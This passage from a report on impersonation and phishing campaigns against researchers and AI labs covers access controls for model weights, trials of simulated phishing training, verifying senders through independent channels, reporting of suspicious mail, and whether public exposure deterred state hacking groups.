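Requiring two people to approve a copy is the only control in the table that would help against a request like Song's, in which an authorised person sends the file herself. It works badly if approvals are handled by email, because an attacker in one engineer's mailbox could write to the second approver as a trusted colleague with a plausible deadline. The request should appear in the access system instead, and the approver should ask the colleague about it in person or by phone.

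Programs need the same access limits as people. Scripts and applications often have broader permissions than they need and weaker protection than staff accounts. Microsoft reported in 2025 that attackers were turning to them as user logins became harder to steal. If a training script's token can read every model in the lab, anyone who copies the token can do the same without a passkey, which would undo much of the separation.

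These measures slow research down, and a university group of six people may not be able to buy extra computers or spare anyone to approve transfers. Such a group can still move unreleased models out of any cloud folder that opens with an email login, delete old access tokens, and give write access only to people who are using it. These steps take a few hours and would keep one stolen mailbox from exposing the group's models.

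## Training, verification and reporting

A passkey cannot stop a researcher from answering an impostor's questions or emailing him a program. People have to notice the deception themselves, and many employers try to teach this with simulated phishing. They send staff a fake phishing email and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

### What the trials of simulated phishing found

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this method over eight months in 2023 by sending more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a university medical centre, about one simulated phishing email a month. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page after clicking.

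The trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Staff who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

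More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Staff who had completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking again, but they may already have been more careful.

UC San Diego also reports that 10 per cent of employees clicked in the first month, and that more than half had clicked at least once by the eighth. An employer should therefore expect most people to make a mistake eventually. The increase does not show that staff got worse, because a running total of people who have ever clicked cannot fall.

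An earlier trial had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent them up to eight simulated phishing emails each. Half of the participants were due to see a training page if they fell for an email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Overconfidence may explain the result, though the study did not establish this.

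Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found an improvement among 4,554 employees, but a warning about the consequences of failing worked as well as a lesson. They concluded that the benefit came from the reminder. Their trial lasted only six weeks, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

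Only one of these studies covers university staff in general. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 faculty and staff at a research university between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5 per cent of the emails and reported 5.6 per cent. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people.

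Clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of clicking. The rise largely disappeared when the lesson urged staff to report suspicious mail or appealed to their emotions, and grew slightly when the lesson marked up the clues in the email. A university that runs these exercises should therefore at least use the lesson page to explain how to report suspicious mail.

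The trials suggest that ordinary simulated phishing does little good and can do some harm. Ho and colleagues point out that the more favourable earlier results mostly came from laboratory studies of volunteers or from workplace studies without a proper control group.

### What a fake vacation policy cannot test

Every simulated email in the San Diego trial contained a link, and clicking it counted as a failure. A professor who answered a harmless first email and then corresponded for weeks with someone posing as a colleague would have passed. Keir Giles, who visited only Google's real website, would also have passed, as would anyone who emailed software to Song Wu.

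The trials therefore don't show whether researchers can learn to recognise a false colleague. Some findings probably carry over, such as how quickly people close a lesson they did not ask for, but others may not. Lain and colleagues attribute most failures to inattention rather than ignorance, but Giles paid close attention and did not know what an app-specific password does. Scott-Railton and colleagues recommend covering these passwords in security training. A two-minute briefing on a current lure might help researchers more than a general course, but none of these trials tested such a briefing.

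A realistic test would be hard to justify. An employer would have to impersonate someone its researchers trust and deceive them for weeks, which might make them warier of their real colleagues.

The San Diego researchers would rather employers spent the money on two-factor authentication and on password managers that work only on the correct domain. A password manager that does not offer a password on a fake login page warns its user at the right moment, although she can still copy the password in by hand.

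### Whom to call, and when

The most reliable way to check a sender is to use a second channel that the sender did not supply. To find contact details on an organisation's official website, the FBI and its partners suggested in 2023, recipients should reach the site through a search engine's unsponsored results instead of a link in the email. The best channel depends on who the sender claims to be:

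- **A colleague the recipient knows.** Call an old number, or speak to them in person.
- **A stranger at a real institution.** Call the department or switchboard and ask to be put through.
- **A stranger who mentions a mutual colleague.** Ask that colleague whether they made the introduction and whether they have ever met the sender.

The last question matters because the colleague may have been fooled too. A friend had vouched for the North Korean persona that sent Alejandro Caceres malicious code. Writing to the supposed sender's real email address is a weaker check than calling, because an attacker who has taken over the account could answer.

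Cloned voices make incoming calls less trustworthy. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who have used text messages and AI-generated voice messages since at least 2023. They discuss a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app. Some ask about trade and security negotiations, or ask the target to introduce them to someone.

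If a known contact writes from a new number, the FBI advises the recipient to confirm it through the old one. The bureau also suggests looking for distorted hands in images and listening for delays on calls, but says AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Calling back on an independently found number is a better test because it works even when the voice is convincing.

A call proposed by the sender doesn't verify the sender's identity, and accepting it can be harmful. In Motherboard's *Professor Says Being Impersonated by Iranian Hackers Was Stressful*, Amin Sabeti, founder of the research group CERTFA, said that after earlier targets spoke to Iranian hackers by phone, the Iranian government published manipulated or out-of-context recordings to discredit the targets.

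A contact who demands proof of identity is not necessarily genuine, since the person posing as Suzanne Maloney did the same. If both sides are genuine, each can confirm the other's identity by calling the other's institution.

Checking every stranger would take too long. A professor who gets 200 requests a year would spend about 17 hours on checks at five minutes each. Scott-Railton and colleagues suggest checking whenever someone asks for information from an account or a change to its settings. It also makes sense to check when someone asks a researcher to log in, run a file, share unpublished work, move to another app or meet in person.

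Requests for an opinion need to be checked early because they may never lead to a suspicious login page or file. An expert can safely point a stranger to her published work, but she should know who is asking before she shares anything she would not publish.

### How people saw through the deception

In at least 16 cases from the 2020 to 2026 campaigns, a person or a company detected the deception. The table sorts these cases by the clue that seems to have been decisive.

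| What exposed the approach | Cases | Who was involved |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the message, name or address | 4 | Kuochun Hung, recipients of the "Novominski" email, Keir Giles in 2024, Christo Grozev |
| A suspicious link or login request | 4 | A target of the false Maloney, two Israeli targets, Mehmet Tohti |
| Contact with the real person or office | 2 | Daniel DePetris, John Moolenaar's staff |
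| An email provider, security software or an outside tip | 3 | Giles in 2025, victims of the false security researchers, OpenAI |
| Not explained publicly | 3 | Alex Engler, Scilla Alecci, whoever reported the false aerospace professor |

Four of the 16 discoveries depended on a mistake in the attackers' message, and better writing tools will remove some of those mistakes. Contact with the person being impersonated can expose an attack even when the message has no mistakes, and it revealed a whole campaign in both cases where it occurred.

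DePetris sent follow-up questions to the real Jenny Town and learned that she had not asked him for an article and was also a target. Insurance Journal's *North Korean Cyber Spies’ New Tactic* (2022), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that some of the false messages copied her full signature but came from an address ending in ".live" instead of ".org". Other analysts evidently did not check in time. Town said some had delivered complete papers or manuscript reviews before they realised what had happened, and Microsoft found that several North Korea experts had given the group information.

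The count cannot show which method works best because nobody has recorded how many people checked a sender and were still deceived, or how many never checked.

### Why a report from one target matters

Impersonated people are often the first to hear about a campaign, because puzzled recipients write to them. They can post a notice on their staff page that lists their real email addresses and describes the lure. Hanns Bjoern Kendel, one of the SOAS academics whose names Charming Kitten used, told Motherboard that the experience was stressful but had put him in touch with interesting people.

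Targets should warn their contacts too. About three weeks after DePetris received the email impersonating Town, someone impersonating him emailed other people, offering $300 to review a manuscript on North Korea's nuclear programme. This second email also asked them to recommend further reviewers, which would have given the attackers more names.

Reporting within an organisation can work quickly. In the 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious mail. On average, around 10 per cent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. In the trial's last five months, the researchers also used the reports to find 252 large phishing campaigns by real attackers. An automatic filter handled most of the reports, leaving only about 1.5 a day for the IT department.

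Reporting works best when many people receive the same email. At the 5.6 per cent reporting rate that Hydari and colleagues found, the chance that at least one of 20 recipients acting independently would report a message is roughly two in three, compared with about one in 18 for a single recipient. Both figures would probably be much lower for a harmless opening message. After their first mailing, the people posing as Maloney approached only one person at a time.

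Institutions need to warn each other about single-target campaigns. In most known cases, such warnings spread informally, through a call to a colleague or a post on social media. Think tanks working on the same subject could set up a shared mailing list for them at almost no cost. Each warning should name the persona and the lure, and should not be sent only to the address that may have been hijacked.

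Universities and governments run more formal reporting channels. The University of Michigan shared Microsoft's findings about an Iranian group with its staff and asks them to send in any suspicious message in its complete original form, including the technical details that normal forwarding leaves out. The FBI asks people to report Kimsuky's approaches even if they were not deceived, to say whether they replied, and to keep the email and its attachments. Its 2023 advisory also lists South Korean phone numbers for reporting and a US reward of up to $5 million for information on North Korea's illicit online activities.

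Email providers can detect attacks that the target misses, as Google did for Giles. Scott-Railton and colleagues suggest that providers regularly remind users of any app-specific passwords on their accounts and ask for approval when a program first uses a new one. But no provider sees the whole conversation if an attacker starts on WhatsApp and continues by email.

People may stay silent if they expect blame. *Engineered Persuasion* argues that employers should not treat users as "the weakest link", because workload, time pressure and workplace norms also affect who gets deceived. Paying for reports doesn't seem to help, since Lain and colleagues saw no benefit from rewards in 2024. In the 2021 trial, employees who learned they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more, although they may have been more diligent anyway.

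A public AI lab could promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports a mistake. This would matter most to a researcher who has sent restricted code abroad and may have broken export rules, though the lab cannot guarantee that the researcher won't be prosecuted.

### Did exposure stop anyone?

| Group | What became public | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| TA415 | American indictments, 2020 | Posed as Moolenaar in 2025 |
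| Diamond Sleet | Google's account of its false researchers, January 2021 | Set up an invented company within two months |
| Charming Kitten | The SOAS campaign, 2021 | Kept inventing conferences and impersonating experts, most recently in 2026 |
| Kimsuky | American sanctions, 2023 | Still writing to experts in August 2026 |
| The group that deceived Giles | Reports by Google and Citizen Lab, June 2025 | Opened new accounts that month and later added new methods |
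| The Maloney and Clawson impersonators | Proofpoint's report, November 2025 | Already quiet since early August |

The first five groups all continued with new accounts and personas. Some also changed their techniques, but none is known to have given up this kind of work. The sixth went quiet before Proofpoint published its report, so publicity cannot explain why. Proofpoint thought related activity was probably continuing.

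Charming Kitten has had the most publicity. Dawn's *Iran-linked hackers pose as journalists in email scam* described the group's use of two journalists' names, Farnaz Fassihi and Azadeh Shafiee. The SOAS campaign began the following year. In September 2022, CERTFA reported that the group had impersonated people including an Atlantic Council employee, and in January 2023 Britain's NCSC issued its advisory. Sophos' *COBALT ILLUSION Masquerades as Atlantic Council Employee*, which uses the firm's name for the group, then reported another persona from the same think tank.

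Nobody knows how many approaches the groups would have made without exposure, so these cases do not prove that it is useless. The groups had to spend time on new accounts and personas, and Google and other companies could shut down the old ones. Publication can also teach attackers which clues to avoid. Scott-Railton and colleagues observe that attackers adapt to the signs users have learned to spot. Publication still seems worthwhile on balance, because it warns future targets about methods the attackers already know.

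Criminal charges have had a more limited effect. Prosecutors charged Song Wu nearly three years after his alleged emails ended, and he was still at large in April 2026. Montenegro's extradition of Amir Barati in the Mabna case shows that charges can lead to the arrest of a suspect who travels. It is unknown whether the risk of arrest deters hackers who stay in their home countries.

### Rules about requests, not nationalities

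By 2026, American, British and Canadian agencies were all warning researchers that a sender may be an impostor. The American agencies particularly stressed checking through an independent channel. In April 2026, UT Austin added that researchers should know which software and materials are subject to export controls before sharing them with anyone, including apparent colleagues. It also recommended security training for laboratories and graduate students as well as IT staff.

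Some of the advice is no longer well supported by evidence. In 2023 the FBI and its partners recommended phishing exercises, which have since done poorly in large trials, and a banner on all email from outside the organisation. Lain and colleagues found that warnings reduced dangerous actions by about two-thirds, but the company in their study put them only on the simulated phishing emails. Professors get much of their mail from outside the university, so they would see a general banner constantly and soon ignore it.

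Research-security policy deals mainly with genuine partners who have hidden or unwelcome ties to a foreign state, not with impersonation. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 called for security programmes at American institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. Britain's Trusted Research guidance helps universities assess partners and funders. In 2024 Canada stopped giving federal grants for sensitive technology research to teams with ties to listed foreign institutions. Such rules might have helped with the Chinese institute that MI5 warned about in September 2026, but they would not have exposed someone posing as Suzanne Maloney, because the real Maloney would pass any background check.

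Restricting contact with people from particular countries would do little to protect a lab from impersonators, because nearly all the impostors in these cases claimed to work for American, European, Israeli, South Korean or Taiwanese institutions. It would also harm genuine foreign researchers and students without a well-known sponsor. In the experiment by Milkman and colleagues, professors answered white men more often than other students, and a general instruction to distrust strangers could widen that gap.

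Strict rules on what leaves the lab are easier to justify. If only a release office can send out restricted software, a researcher doesn't have to judge whether a friendly email is genuine, and she can refuse without offending a real colleague. The rule causes delays, which matter most in fast collaborations and when another group needs code to check a published result. A lab can limit these delays by applying the rule only to unreleased weights, unpublished test questions, access tokens and export-controlled code, and publishing everything else openly. It can also state on its contact page that staff will call back before sharing restricted material, so that genuine colleagues expect the call.
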